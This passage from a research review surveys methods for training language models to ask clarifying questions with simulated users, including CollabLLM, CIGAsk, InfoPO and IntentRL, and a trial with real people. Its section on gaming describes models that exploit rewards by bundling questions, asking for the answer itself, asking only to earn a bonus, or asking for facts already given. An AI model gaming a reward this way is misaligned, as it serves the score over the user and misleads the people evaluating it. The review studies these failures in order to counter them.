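With 50 conversations, removing the simulated continuation hardly changed the model's choices (from 82.2 to 81.4) but lowered the score of its answers after asking from 57.2 to 50.1. The continuation seems mainly to have taught the model to use what the user told it, as in STaR-GATE.

ACT's advantage over fine-tuning shrinks with more data. On a task of writing database queries, ACT trained on 50 conversations produced the right result 44 percent of the time, twice as often as fine-tuning. With 250 conversations, ACT reached 52 percent and fine-tuning 51 percent. Fine-tuning on all 14,000 available conversations reached 63 percent.

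ACT also depends on people correctly labelling when to ask. Chen and colleagues call this their biggest limitation, because these labels are often unreliable. If a turn is labelled as an answer, ACT rejects any question at that point, even one that would have led to a better result. ACT considers the outcome of the conversation only when the model's choice to ask or answer matches the label.

### Rewarding the effect of a reply

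Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, dispense with labels of when to ask. For each candidate reply, they simulate three continuations of up to two further turns and average the scores of the resulting conversations:

score = task success − length penalty + interactivity

Task success is, for example, the share of tests a program passes. The length penalty grows with the amount of text, up to a maximum of 1. A language model rates interactivity from 0 to 1. The simulator is given the user's goal but is instructed to make little effort, start with vague requests and sometimes make mistakes.

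In one of CollabLLM's examples, the simulated user wants a function that splits a text file into words. An ordinary model writes a complete program that also removes common words, which the user didn't ask for. CollabLLM asks about the user's preferences first. A judge of helpfulness prefers the complete program. Both replies score zero on immediate task success, because the program is wrong and the question contains no program. The score clearly favours the question only after the next turns are simulated.

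Wu and colleagues describe their score as an estimate of a reply's causal effect. Training on finished conversations instead teaches a model which replies tend to occur in successful ones. Some users explain themselves well whatever the assistant asks, so a useless question can look good because a talkative user answered it. CollabLLM avoids this by comparing different replies to the same user at the same point. The estimate still depends on how realistic the simulator is, and three short continuations are a small sample.

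They trained Llama-3.1-8B in several ways and compared it with the same model instructed to ask clarifying questions. With DPO and fresh simulations during training, the pass rate on coding tasks rose from 11.0 to 13.0 percent and accuracy on maths problems from 12.5 to 16.5 percent. On an article-writing task, similarity to the article the user had in mind rose from 35.0 to 36.8 out of 100. Interactivity on the same task improved far more, from 62 to 92, but that is weak evidence that the model understood users better, because training rewarded interactivity directly and the judge was told to give the top mark only to an assistant that "asks all relevant questions".

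The model learned to ask more often, including when it had no need to. Wu and colleagues trained it on coding, then tested it on questions about passages of text. It asked for clarification on about 53 percent of the ambiguous questions, up from 16 percent before training, and on about 28 percent of the clear ones, up from 10 percent.

### What people thought of CollabLLM

Wu and colleagues also recruited 201 people on Mechanical Turk to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with an assistant. Each person talked for at least eight turns with CollabLLM, the original model, or the original model with instructions to ask questions, without knowing which. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6 percent and cut the time spent by 10.4 percent compared with the original model. Fifty-seven percent of CollabLLM's users rated their document very good, as did 39 percent of the original model's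 users.

The model instructed to ask was slower than either of the other two, and one participant complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". Training therefore achieved something that instructions alone did not. CollabLLM's users had a similar but milder complaint, that it asked for information they had already given.

The participants rated documents they had been paid to write on topics from a set list. The eight-turn minimum also suited an assistant that asks questions. Someone who wants a quick draft of a real letter might prefer the original model. The study covers only writing, so it doesn't show whether training with simulated users helps people in general.

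### Which question deserves the credit?

The four methods need different data and leave different problems unsolved.

| Method | Data | What counts as success | Main problem left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-turn labels | Questions with several people's answers | Share of users who get the answer they expect | Asking costs almost nothing, and there is only one question |
| STaR-GATE | Requests, characters and ideal answers | Probability of the ideal answer | Copies every question in a winning conversation |
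| ACT | Conversations with labels of when to ask | Agreement with the label, then a correct answer | Repeats the labellers' mistakes |
| CollabLLM | Tasks with a way to score the result | Task success, brevity and interactivity | Can reward asking for its own sake |

STaR-GATE is the easiest method to extend to requests like the dinner, because ideal answers and simulated characters are easy to produce for almost any subject. It also gives the least information about which questions helped. Suppose the model asks about napkins, allergies and rice, and the conversation is selected because the host mentioned Ana. Fine-tuning then makes all three questions more probable. Another conversation with an excellent question about allergies may be rejected because the host misunderstands the next question, and the excellent question is then discarded too.

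With enough conversations, some of these errors cancel out, because the napkin question will appear in losing conversations about as often as in winning ones. But that also means training does little to remove the question. Reinforcement learning has the same problem if it uses one score for the whole conversation. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) points out that GRPO, a common algorithm, gives every word in a conversation the same credit.

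In some tasks, developers can find out which step helped by comparing different actions taken from the same situation. This rarely works for recorded conversations because, as *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) notes, two free-text conversations hardly ever reach an identical state. ACT and CollabLLM create the comparison by going back to one point in a conversation and trying something else. ACT then trains the model on the whole winning continuation, including any pointless questions in it. CollabLLM scores one reply at a time, but if a reply asks about both the napkins and the nuts, both questions get the same score. It also has to simulate several conversations for every reply it scores, so other researchers have looked for ways to reward single questions directly. For example, *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) rewards each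 question for the new information it draws out.

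## How can training reward the right question at the right time?

To ask well, an assistant must learn to tell whether a request needs a question and to choose a question whose answer will help. It may learn one skill without the other. For example, it might notice that the dinner request is vague but ask an unhelpful question, such as one about the napkins.

A single score at the end of each conversation teaches both skills poorly, partly because pointless questions get credit along with good ones. Another reason is that the scores in a group can be identical. The GRPO algorithm has the model hold several conversations about the same request and compares each score with the group's average, so the model learns nothing from a group whose scores are all the same. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that early in training this happened in 31 to 42 percent of groups on two collections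 of tasks. On a third, with long tasks that the models usually failed, it happened in 76 to 81 percent.

*When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) describes an assistant that began asking too few questions during reinforcement learning. The assistant had to work out which item in a shop a user meant. It gained 1 point for the right item, lost 1 for a wrong one and lost 0.1 for each question. Before reinforcement learning, it had learned from ideal examples to ask the right number of questions 98 percent of the time. By the end of one of the five reinforcement learning runs with GRPO, it answered after a single question in 84 percent of the cases that needed more.

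Their alternative, BACE, separates the two skills. A model with fixed weights writes one question and one answer at each turn, and reinforcement learning trains only a small add-on that picks between them. In cases that needed two questions, BACE found the right item after exactly two questions 85 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for GRPO. However, the decision was easy because the assistant had a list of the possible items, which nobody can provide for a dinner. Over 99 percent of BACE's decisions followed the rule of asking while more than one item was left.

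### Scoring a question by the reply

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* introduced CIGAsk in September 2026. CIGAsk trains one model with a separate reward for each skill. Its main test uses PACIFIC, the collection of questions about companies' financial tables. In one example, a user asks for an "operating loss carryforward amount", but the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. GPT-4o plays the user, with 2019 as the intended year.

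The reward for a question depends on how much the reply helps another model predict the correct answer:

question reward = 0.3 × (log P(correct answer, with the reply) − log P(correct answer, without the reply))

The logarithms are natural, and both probabilities come from a frozen model, a copy that training leaves unchanged. Suppose the frozen model gives the correct figure a probability of 20 percent without the user's reply. The assistant asks which period the user means, the user says "as of December 31, 2019", and the probability rises to 80 percent. The difference is log 4, or 1.39, so the reward for the question is 0.42. If the assistant had asked for "more context" and the user had only repeated the request, the probability might have risen to 22 percent, and the reward would have been 0.03.

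This is close to expected information gain, but it uses the user's actual reply and is calculated only for the correct answer. A question gets a negative reward if the reply makes the correct answer less probable. The researchers keep the difference between −0.5 and 2 so that one strange reply can't dominate training.

The model holds five conversations about each request, and training compares each question's reward with those of the other questions in those conversations. In the example, training would make the question about the period more likely and the request for context less likely, although both received some reward. The score for the final answer still applies to the whole conversation, so a pointless question can get some credit for a good result.

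A question reward can't teach a model to ask if it never asks. CIGAsk therefore adds a bonus that depends on whether people labelled the request as ambiguous:

| | Model asks at least once | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

Asking about an ambiguous request earns 0.6 more than not asking, while asking about a clear one earns 0.3 less, so the bonus favours asking. A second or third question earns no further bonus.

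The scoring model is frozen because a model that scored its own questions would change the scores as it learned. If it learned to predict that users mean 2019, the reply "2019" would hardly change its prediction, and a good question would receive almost no reward. When the model in training did the scoring, it asked about only 23 percent of ambiguous requests, compared with 87 percent with a frozen scorer. Its answers after asking were also much worse.

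### What each reward taught the model

The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,952 requests. The answer scores are F1 scores, which measure how closely an answer's words match those of the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear | Answer score | Answer score after asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, but the prompt offers both options | 33% | 41% | 48.1 | 41.8 |
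| Fine-tuning only | 0% | 0% | 58.1 | – |
| Reward for the final answer | 9% | 4% | 68.3 | 65.7 |
| Final answer and question reward | 17% | 4% | 73.6 | 73.3 |
| Final answer and bonus | 76% | 17% | 74.4 | 70.0 |
| All three (CIGAsk) | 87% | 26% | 79.5 | 76.8 |

The bonus mainly taught the model whether to ask. Without it, the model rarely asked about ambiguous requests. The question reward mainly improved what the model learned by asking, and it mattered more for a smaller, 3-billion-parameter model. Without it, this model asked questions about as often, but its answers after asking scored close to zero.

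The model asked clarifying questions about 26 percent of clear requests, and only about 16 percent of the requests in PACIFIC are ambiguous. Out of 100 requests, it would question 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones, so most of its questions would go to users whose requests were already clear. The same rewards produced far less over-asking with two other base models. One of these, based on Gemma 2, asked about 81 percent of ambiguous requests and 3 percent of clear ones.

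Each of these results comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences are hard to trust. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered the answer score from 79.5 to 70.3, a larger drop than removing the bonus caused. Part of that drop may be chance, but it is much harder to explain by chance why one model asked about 17 percent of ambiguous requests and another asked about 87 percent.

The question reward also depends on the simulated user answering correctly. When a small model played the user, the assistant learned to ask about only 46 percent of ambiguous requests. The researchers checked eight of the small model's replies, and only one matched what the user was supposed to mean. In one case, the assistant asked which expense the user meant, and the small model named research and development instead of selling and administration, so the assistant could lose reward for asking a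 good question.

### Rewarding questions that change the next step

InfoPO scores questions without a correct answer. Its reward is the average, over the words of the model's next message or action, of

log P(word, with the reply) − log P(word, with "No information found." in place of the reply)

Suppose the assistant asks about allergies, the host replies that Ana can't eat nuts, and the assistant writes a menu without almonds. If it would have been unlikely to write that menu without the reply, the question earns a high reward. A question about napkins earns little if the assistant then writes the menu it would have written anyway.

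Any change earns a reward, even a change for the worse. If the host mentions having served paella last week and the assistant wrongly concludes that they are tired of rice, the question is still rewarded, whereas CIGAsk would give it a negative reward. Kong and colleagues rely on the score for the finished task to correct such mistakes. They give the question reward the most weight when all the conversations in a group have the same final score, because the assistant would then learn nothing from GRPO alone, and they reduce the weight as the final scores spread out.

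InfoPO's score also drifts, because the model being trained calculates it. CIGAsk's experiment suggests that such drift can do harm, but the experiment isn't a direct test of InfoPO, which scores the model's next step rather than the correct answer. InfoPO trained fairly steadily in its own tests. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it averaged 0.455 across three collections of tasks, compared with 0.410 for the best competing training method. Some of these tasks, such as persuading a simulated user or working out a hidden mathematical rule, have little to do with clarifying, so the average is only a rough measure of how well the model asks clarifying questions.

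### Letting the operator set the cost of asking

Neither CIGAsk nor InfoPO considers how much a question would bother a particular user. A driver using a voice assistant may prefer a short question to a long list of possible answers, while someone at a desk may prefer the list. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained a model that reads the costs as part of its instructions and tries to maximise

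score = accuracy − question cost × number of questions − word cost × length of the answer

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100. The best policy follows the value-of-information rule, but the model learns this policy from practice conversations instead of calculating the value each time.

Training on the highest-scoring conversations would teach the model to guess. Suppose a user asks how many national basketball championships Louisville has won, without specifying the men's or women's team. If the simulated user happens to mean the men's team, an assistant that guesses "men's" answers correctly without losing points for asking a question. Berant and colleagues therefore average the score of each strategy, such as guessing or asking first, over all the possible meanings. They train only on conversations that use the strategy with the best average.

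Across ambiguous and clear factual questions, the trained model asked for clarification in 55 percent of conversations when asking carried no penalty, 43 percent at a penalty of 2 and 18 percent at a penalty of 20. It also adjusted sensibly to penalties it hadn't seen in training. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was given the penalty values without the training, asked more often as the penalty rose. Gemini 3 Flash adjusted in the right direction but listed several answers too often. Both Gemini models date from 2025, and newer ones may handle the instructions better.

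The trained model was better at changing how often it asked than at deciding which questions to drop. When raising the penalty for asking from 0 to 20 changed the best strategy for a request, the model made the right change in 45 percent of cases. It could ask only one question per conversation, so there was no need to divide credit between questions. Someone also has to choose the penalties, and an operator's choice may not match how willing a user is to answer questions.

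### Questions before a long research task

An agent that writes research reports may work for half an hour before the user can see that it misunderstood the request. Asking first takes much less time. In *IntentRL*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to ask the user questions before another agent starts the research.

They began with 50 research tasks that had detailed marking criteria. They removed details from each request and treated them as the simulated user's hidden wishes. They also inferred further wishes from the criteria, such as an interest in market trends. Each question then receives

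question score = 2 × closeness to a hidden wish + format score

A separate program measures how close the question's meaning is to that of the nearest wish worth asking about at that point. The format score is 1 for a single question, 0.5 for a double question and 0 for anything longer. A question that repeats an earlier one, goes off topic or only restates the request loses points instead. Each question gets its own score straight away, so a bad question later doesn't reduce the credit for a good one.

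In tests with nine questions per task, about 36 percent of the model's questions matched a hidden wish, compared with 21 percent for the best alternative and 11 percent for OpenAI's research agent. Without the deductions for repetition and irrelevance, the figure fell to 13 percent. Reports by OpenAI's agent scored 44.9 after IntentRL's questions, 40.3 after the agent's own questions and 36.6 with no questions. With Qwen's research agent, report quality fell when Luo and colleagues raised the limit from nine questions to twelve.

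These scores probably overstate how well the method works. The simulated user's wishes came partly from the criteria used to mark the reports, so the questions could reveal some of those criteria. The gain was smaller on a different test that used profiles of real people, where the personalisation score of reports by Qwen's agent rose from 5.7 to 6.2. IntentRL also asks a fixed number of questions, so it learns what to ask but not whether to ask.

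### How a model can game these rewards

A model may learn to earn reward in ways that don't help the user. For example, it can bundle several questions into one, asking about the date, the budget, the guests' allergies and the style of the evening in a single sentence. IntentRL's format score only weakly discourages this. A second part lowers the score by 0.5 points, which the model regains if that part is 0.25 closer to a hidden wish. Berant and colleagues apply the same penalty to a question with four parts as to a simple one. CIGAsk instructs its simulated user to answer only one point at a time. None of the three papers tested how much bundling would occur without these safeguards.

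Counting questions can understate how much a model asks for, because one question can contain several requests. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a model called CLARITI to ask about incomplete bug reports. A coding agent fixed 36.8 percent of the bugs after CLARITI asked an average of 3.0 questions, and 35.6 percent after GPT-5 asked an average of 5.1. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-5 Nano asked for the commands, the build process and any custom scripts, which counted as a single question. GPT-5 Nano was not trained on the paper's reward, so models may bundle questions even without an incentive to do so.

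A model could also ask for the answer itself. In the financial example, "What was the amount?" would earn the highest reward if the simulated user gave the figure. A real user who knew the figure would not have asked. CIGAsk instructs its simulated user to act as though it doesn't know the answer and never to mention numbers. Berant and colleagues also give their simulator rules against revealing too much. Neither paper reports what a model would learn if the simulator broke these rules more often.

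Asking just to collect the bonus is the best tested of the three. CIGAsk gives a reward of 0.3 for any question about an ambiguous request, even a useless one. The smaller model without a question reward kept asking but gave almost no correct answers afterwards, which shows the danger. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) reports a related case, in which a model trained to write realistic conversation began adding needless clarifying questions because the model judging its replies gave higher scores to replies that included them. When the researchers tried a reward based on length, the model found other ways to raise its score, though a stronger judge was harder to exploit.

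Kong and colleagues checked whether InfoPO rewarded vague questions such as "Could you tell me more?", which can draw long replies that change the model's next step. Among the 10 percent of turns with the highest question rewards, 59 percent asked for specific information the task needed and 12 percent asked vague questions. When the researchers kept the weight on the question reward fixed, the share of specific questions fell to 32 percent, the share of vague ones rose to 31 percent, and conversations grew from 10.4 to 13.5 turns. Letting the reward for the final result dominate when it was informative seems to have prevented much of the gaming of the question reward.

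Vijayvargiya and colleagues point out that a model can also earn reward by asking for information the user has already given. For example, if a user writes that a program failed with exit code 1, the model can ask for the exit code. The user can easily answer, so training that rewards answerable questions would reward this one. CLARITI's training first rejects sets of questions that mostly ask for facts already in the report, then sets that reuse the same general questions for every fault. It also checks whether the user could answer and whether the information matters. Without the answerability check, the coding agent fixed 24.4 percent of the faults, barely more than the 22.4 percent it fixed without any questions.

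### When there is no correct answer

These rewards depend on a known correct answer or a substitute for one. CIGAsk needs the answer to every training request and a label for whether the request is ambiguous. Berant and colleagues' method needs every possible meaning of a request with its answer, and IntentRL needs a list of hidden wishes. InfoPO can score a question without a known correct answer but still needs a score for the finished task. Without that score, its average fell from 0.455 to 0.312, not far above the untrained model's 0.267.

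A dinner has no single correct menu. A developer could invent an ideal menu for each simulated host, much as STaR-GATE has GPT-4 write an ideal answer. The reward would then measure how far each reply moved the assistant towards that menu. A question that led to a different but equally good dinner might get no reward.

*CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) uses disagreement between models to avoid part of this problem. Several models answer the same request, and a program groups the answers by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups. High entropy suggests that the request is unclear. CLAIM then simulates a reply to each candidate question and picks the question after which the models agree most. The method needs no human labels, but models can agree on an answer that doesn't suit the user. For example, they might all suggest romesco sauce when a guest can't eat nuts. A separate model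 checks whether the request lacks essential information, which may catch some of these cases. Models may also disagree about a dinner simply because many menus would be good.

A host who hasn't decided what they want is harder still to handle. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) uses a reward like CIGAsk's, but with the user's goal in place of the correct answer. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) extends it to agents that can check a fact instead of asking the user. The earlier paper shows that the reward can also be written as

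log (P(reply, given the user's goal) / P(reply))

In the earlier paella example, 75 percent of hosts who wanted rice named a rice dish, compared with 55 percent of all hosts. If a host who wants rice says "paella", the reward is log (0.75 / 0.55), or 0.31. The reward is the same when calculated from the assistant's belief that the host wants rice, which rises from 60 to 82 percent. The two calculations agree only if the goal exists before the question and the question doesn't change it. A host who decides on rice while answering has no earlier goal to put into the formula. The simulated users that trained CIGAsk and IntentRL never decide on a goal while answering.

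## Does practice with simulated users help real people?

A model that has learned to question simulated users may still be bad at questioning real people, who often don't answer promptly, keep to the subject or know what they want, as simulated users usually do. M R and colleagues ran the most direct test. They trained a small model entirely on simulated conversations and, in October 2026, reported a preregistered trial of it, with the design and analysis fixed in advance.

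### Hiding details from a picture

The assistant's task is to describe a photograph well enough for an image generator to recreate it. M R and colleagues started with people's long descriptions of real photographs. A language model split each description into 20 to 45 details and wrote a yes-or-no check for each one, such as "Is the caution sign weathered?" The researchers hid between 1 and 15 of the details, favoring important ones, and had a model turn the rest into a short request. One request was for a yellow caution sign on a dark pole, with two birds on a light pole nearby. The hidden details were the black horse and buggy drawn on the sign, the blue sky, a tree and five others.

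The model in training, Qwen3-8B, sees only the request. It asks one short question for each hidden detail. The simulated user answers from the full description, or says it has no preference if the description doesn't cover the point. The model then writes its own complete description of the picture. Another language model, the judge, runs the checks for the hidden details on what the model wrote, and the reward is the share of checks that pass.

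Training uses groups of 32 conversations about the same request and, as in GRPO, compares each conversation's reward with its group's average. This removes most of the credit for easy guesses. If the model always guesses that the sky is blue, it earns that point in every conversation, so the average rises by the same amount and the model learns nothing from the guess. The reward also distinguishes a conversation that uncovered six details from one that uncovered five, which a simple right-or-wrong score couldn't do.

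### What the model learned in simulation

M R and colleagues trained two versions of an assistant. One trained with a patient simulated user, which answers every question. The other trained with an impatient simulated user, which stops answering at an unpredictable point, on average after about two thirds of the questions. The table shows the percentage of hidden details each version recovered on 78 new requests, which had about 8.6 hidden details each.

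| Test | Untrained | Trained with patient users | Trained with impatient users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions allowed | 15 | 14 | 18 |
| One question per hidden detail, patient user | 28 | 78 | 76 |
| One question per hidden detail, impatient user | 28 | 69 | 66 |
| Model decides when to stop, patient user | 12 | 70 | 63 |
| Model decides when to stop, impatient user | 13 | 62 | 58 |

When the model could ask a patient user one question per hidden detail, training raised its recovery of those details from 27.7 to 78.2 percent. Training made almost no difference when the model couldn't ask anything, so better guessing about what photographs contain doesn't explain the gain. Questions added about 13 percentage points to what the untrained model could guess, and about 65 to what the trained model could guess.

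The trained models were worse at deciding when to stop asking questions. With a patient user, the version trained with patient users asked about 1.9 fewer questions than there were hidden details, and the other version asked 4.8 fewer, so both recovered less of the hidden detail. Training fixed the number of questions, so the models never practised this decision. They still asked far more than the untrained model, which rarely asked anything when it had the choice.

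Practice with impatient users gave the model no clear advantage, even when the user in the test was impatient too. M R and colleagues had expected this practice to teach the model to ask its most valuable questions first. One possible reason for the result is that the reward counted every hidden detail equally, so the model gained nothing by asking about a major detail, such as the horse and buggy, before a minor one, such as the position of the birds.

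The simulator also revealed more than its instructions allowed. It was supposed to give one detail at a time and refuse open-ended questions. When the researchers checked 667 of its answers to the model trained with patient users, 31 percent contained two or more hidden details and only 5 percent were refusals. The model had usually named a topic, such as the background, without asking about a particular property. M R and colleagues conclude that the model wasn't simply exploiting the simulator, because the answers stayed on topic and almost never volunteered anything. Even so, a stricter simulator would have rewarded these broad questions less.

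### Seventy-six people and a photograph

The trial with people compared the untrained model with the version trained with patient users. Each of the 76 participants played six rounds, three with each version in random order. In each round, the participant looked at a photograph, wrote a prompt for it and answered up to 15 questions from the assistant, one at a time, stopping whenever they liked. The assistant then wrote a description, which the participant didn't see, and the image generator produced one picture from it. The researchers promised a bonus for pictures that closely matched the photograph, which stayed on the screen throughout. They relaxed one preregistered rule, the minimum session length, which let them keep three people who had finished a little too quickly.

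M R and colleagues measured the match using a program that turns any text or image into a list of numbers, so that similar things get similar lists. The similarity between two lists can be at most 1. The table shows how much the conversation raised similarity to the target, compared with using only the person's first prompt.

| Comparison | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Final description and the photograph's full description | 0.0177 | 0.0350 |
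| Generated image and the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |
| Generated image and the photograph's full description | 0.0111 | 0.0251 |

Training roughly doubled what people gained from the conversation, but the gain was small to begin with. The generated images got closer to the photographs by less than 0.01 on a scale that goes up to 1. The version a person used explained less than 2 percent of the variation in these gains. On a fourth measure, which compares the final description with the photograph itself, the conversation made the match slightly worse with both versions, though less so with the trained one. Nobody asked people which images looked closer, so it is unclear whether they would notice the difference.

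The paper's headline estimates, 0.034 for descriptions and 0.014 for images, are about twice the differences in the table because they compare conversations with the same number of answers. That comparison is useful for judging the quality of the questions. But training also made conversations shorter, so the differences in the table better show its overall effect on users.

The benefit was also much smaller than in simulation, where training improved the match between descriptions by about 0.16 if the simulated user answered every question. This must be partly because people left the assistant less to find out. Half of them wrote first prompts of 74 words or more, and they answered only a few questions.

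Participants answered 2.81 questions per round with the trained model and 4.90 with the untrained one, and rounds took 440 seconds on average instead of 534. But the trained model's questions were about 21 words longer and participants' answers about 17 words longer, so people read and wrote more in total (267 words of questions and answers compared with 195). For the same number of answers, rounds took about the same time with both models.

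The untrained model tended to ask narrow questions, such as whether a statue was Roman or Greek. The trained model more often asked what to include in the background or foreground. People answered these broad questions in full sentences that covered several things at once. The simulator had answered in much the same way, against its instructions, which may have made it more realistic in this respect.

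The reason people stopped sooner is less clear. M R and colleagues suggest that people stopped once they felt they had told the assistant enough, and propose simulating users whose patience depends on how much they still have to say. People may also have found the long questions tiring. The trial measured time and words, but not effort or satisfaction, so it can't separate the two explanations.

### What a fixed picture leaves out

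Participants in the trial had a target photograph that someone else had chosen, so the right answer was always in front of them. If the assistant asked about the background, they could look at the photograph, whereas a host planning a dinner has nothing to look at. The fixed target also meant that participants' wishes couldn't change during the trial. M R and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that people often want to leave some decisions to the assistant.

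The trial also covered only one kind of task and one small model, which it compared only with the same model before training. A larger model might ask better questions without this practice. The habit the model acquired is simple enough that an instruction such as "ask what the background should include" might have produced some of it, though nobody tested that. Participants decided when each conversation ended, so the trial did not test how well the trained model judges when to stop, which was its main weakness in simulation.

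### Asking people about their own preferences

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, ran a larger trial in which people answered for themselves. Their method, GATE, doesn't involve training. They instructed GPT-4 to question people about one of three subjects: which online articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. The 388 participants spent five minutes either answering GPT-4's questions or describing their preferences in another way, such as writing a paragraph. They then judged new cases, and GPT-4 tried to predict their judgements from what they had told it.

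Li and colleagues tried three styles of question: yes-or-no questions, open-ended questions, and invented examples for the person to judge. Questioning led to better predictions than the person's own paragraph in 6 of 10 comparisons, or 7 of 10 when early progress counted for more. Yes-or-no questions did better on all three subjects, although the advantage on the moral question was too uncertain to rely on. People generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less so.

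The email task shows how a person's own description can be incomplete. One participant wrote that addresses should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu". On average, the written paragraphs made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than having no information, though this may be due to chance.

Li and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4's questions had changed what people wanted. For each new case, they compared the share of people who said yes after being questioned with the share who said yes after writing a paragraph, and saw no shift. The check would miss changes that cancelled out, for example if the questions pushed some people towards an article and others away from it.

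GATE therefore provides evidence for asking people about their own preferences, which the picture trial can't. It doesn't show that practice with simulated users would improve an assistant's questions. When Li and colleagues replaced the participants with GPT-4 playing invented people, the simulated participants behaved much like real ones in the tasks about articles and email addresses, but not in the task about a moral question.

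### When people help more than the simulator

In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on several kinds of conversation with simulated users, including travel booking, persuasion and puzzles. In a small pilot, five doctoral students in computer science then took the simulator's place in two guessing games. In the game where the model has to work out what the user is thinking of, the smaller model guessed right 61 percent of the time with GPT-4o as the user and 78 percent with the students. The larger model guessed right 56 percent of the time with GPT-4o and 78 percent with the students.

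The students did better than the simulator because they gave hints. GPT-4o usually replied with "Yes", "No" or "Maybe", whereas one student explained that an event was in the past, "but not that far". The researchers had asked the students not to reveal answers, but they treated the game as a joint effort. No untrained model played with the students, so we learn more about them than about the training. M R and colleagues also object that the simplified set-up made it easy for answers to leak.

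In Ask2Decide, by contrast, people were far more likely than an ordinary simulator to leave out the fact that would have corrected a plan. So a simulator can be less helpful than real people in one task and more helpful in another. The students knew the answer and were enjoying a game, while someone who rejects a delivery plan may not realise which fact the agent is missing.

### How simulated users differ from real ones

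Simulators that are too helpful seem to be the more common problem. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people playing airline or shop customers with 31 simulators on the same 165 tasks. The same customer-service agent, based on GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6 percent of the conversations with people and in up to 77.8 percent of those with a simulator.

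Simulated customers were easier for the agent to help than real people. A person might ask for help with "a return under Sarah", while a simulated customer would supply a full name, an email address, an order number and a date in the first message. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49 percent of messages were polite and 1 percent were short, compared with 15 percent and 29 percent for people. The simulated customers also complained less when something went wrong and tended to suggest another approach. An assistant trained on such customers gets little practice at asking for an order number, because they usually provide it without being asked.

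Newer simulators also reveal more in their first message than people do. In the real conversations that *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) examines, people stated 56 percent of what they wanted in their first message, while simulators based on GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro stated much more. *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) compared how people and simulated users talk to an assistant while acting in a virtual world. The simulated users announced their next action in 24 percent of their remarks, compared with 1 percent for people, who more often asked questions or corrected the assistant. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites earlier findings that simulated participants answer more accurately than people, and that models playing searchers or pupils know more than they should.

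Simulators are also poor judges of how a conversation went. In Zhou and colleagues' study, GPT-5.1 rated the agent much higher than people did on how human it seemed and whether they would use it again. The automatic check of the shop's or airline's records was no substitute for people's judgment, because people considered the task a success in 71 percent of the conversations that failed the check. Using either as a reward could train an assistant to do things its users don't value.

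Some simulators pass for people. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four annotators read pairs of coding sessions, one with a real user and one with a simulated user, and tried to pick the real one. They chose the simulated session 46 percent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. But this doesn't show that an assistant would learn the same habits from the simulator as from a person.

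### Does a more realistic simulator train a better assistant?

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested how the choice of simulator affects what the assistant learns. They trained copies of one small assistant with different simulated users and kept everything else the same. Some simulators were ordinary language models instructed to play a user. Another was a model they had fine-tuned on real people's messages in WildChat to write the user's side of a conversation. In every case, judge models scored the whole conversation, and that score was the reward.

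They compared the assistants in two ways. In the first, each assistant wrote the next reply in 1,024 past conversations with real users, and models graded the replies against a checklist. In the second, 283 people worked on a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two assistants side by side, and chose the better reply at every turn. The table shows how often each trained assistant beat the untrained one.

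| Simulated user in training | Past conversations | People |
|---|---|---|
| Model playing a user | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| The same, with real opening messages | 59.9% | not tested |
| Model playing a user with a described personality | 61.3% | not tested |
| Model fine-tuned on real users' messages | 68.4% | 58.1% |

Practice with the ordinary role-playing model raised the assistant's score with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but made no detectable difference to real people. The assistant scored only 72.9 with the fine-tuned simulator, so it had apparently learned to satisfy one kind of user. Using a larger role-playing model brought no clear improvement, whereas a larger fine-tuned simulator produced a better assistant.

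Fine-tuning on human messages is only a partial solution, however. The four specialised user models in Zhou and colleagues' comparison resembled people less than the best ordinary models did, partly because they couldn't follow a complicated role. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* also reports that, for most fine-tuned simulators, 19 to 51 percent of messages did nothing to advance the task, compared with 7 percent of real users' messages. But *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026) found that a fine-tuned model with half a billion parameters imitated customers well, while GPT-4o-mini with instructions alone seemed very unrealistic. How well fine-tuning works probably depends on how closely the human conversations match the task.

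Suh and colleagues' result seems to conflict with the picture trial, where training with an ordinary role-playing simulator helped people somewhat. CollabLLM also used a role-playing simulator, and people were more satisfied with its assistant than with the original. The three studies differ in their models, rewards and comparisons, so the simulator may not explain the different results.

The kind of task may also matter. Suh and colleagues found that, on past conversations, the choice of simulator made the largest difference in creative writing and no clear difference in maths or coding, where a reply is right or wrong regardless of the user. Describing a photograph is closer to maths or coding, because both the simulator and a real person report what is there. Planning a dinner involves both facts and taste. A role-playing simulator could probably teach an assistant to ask about allergies,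 but it may poorly predict how a real host would react to a question about the mood of the evening.

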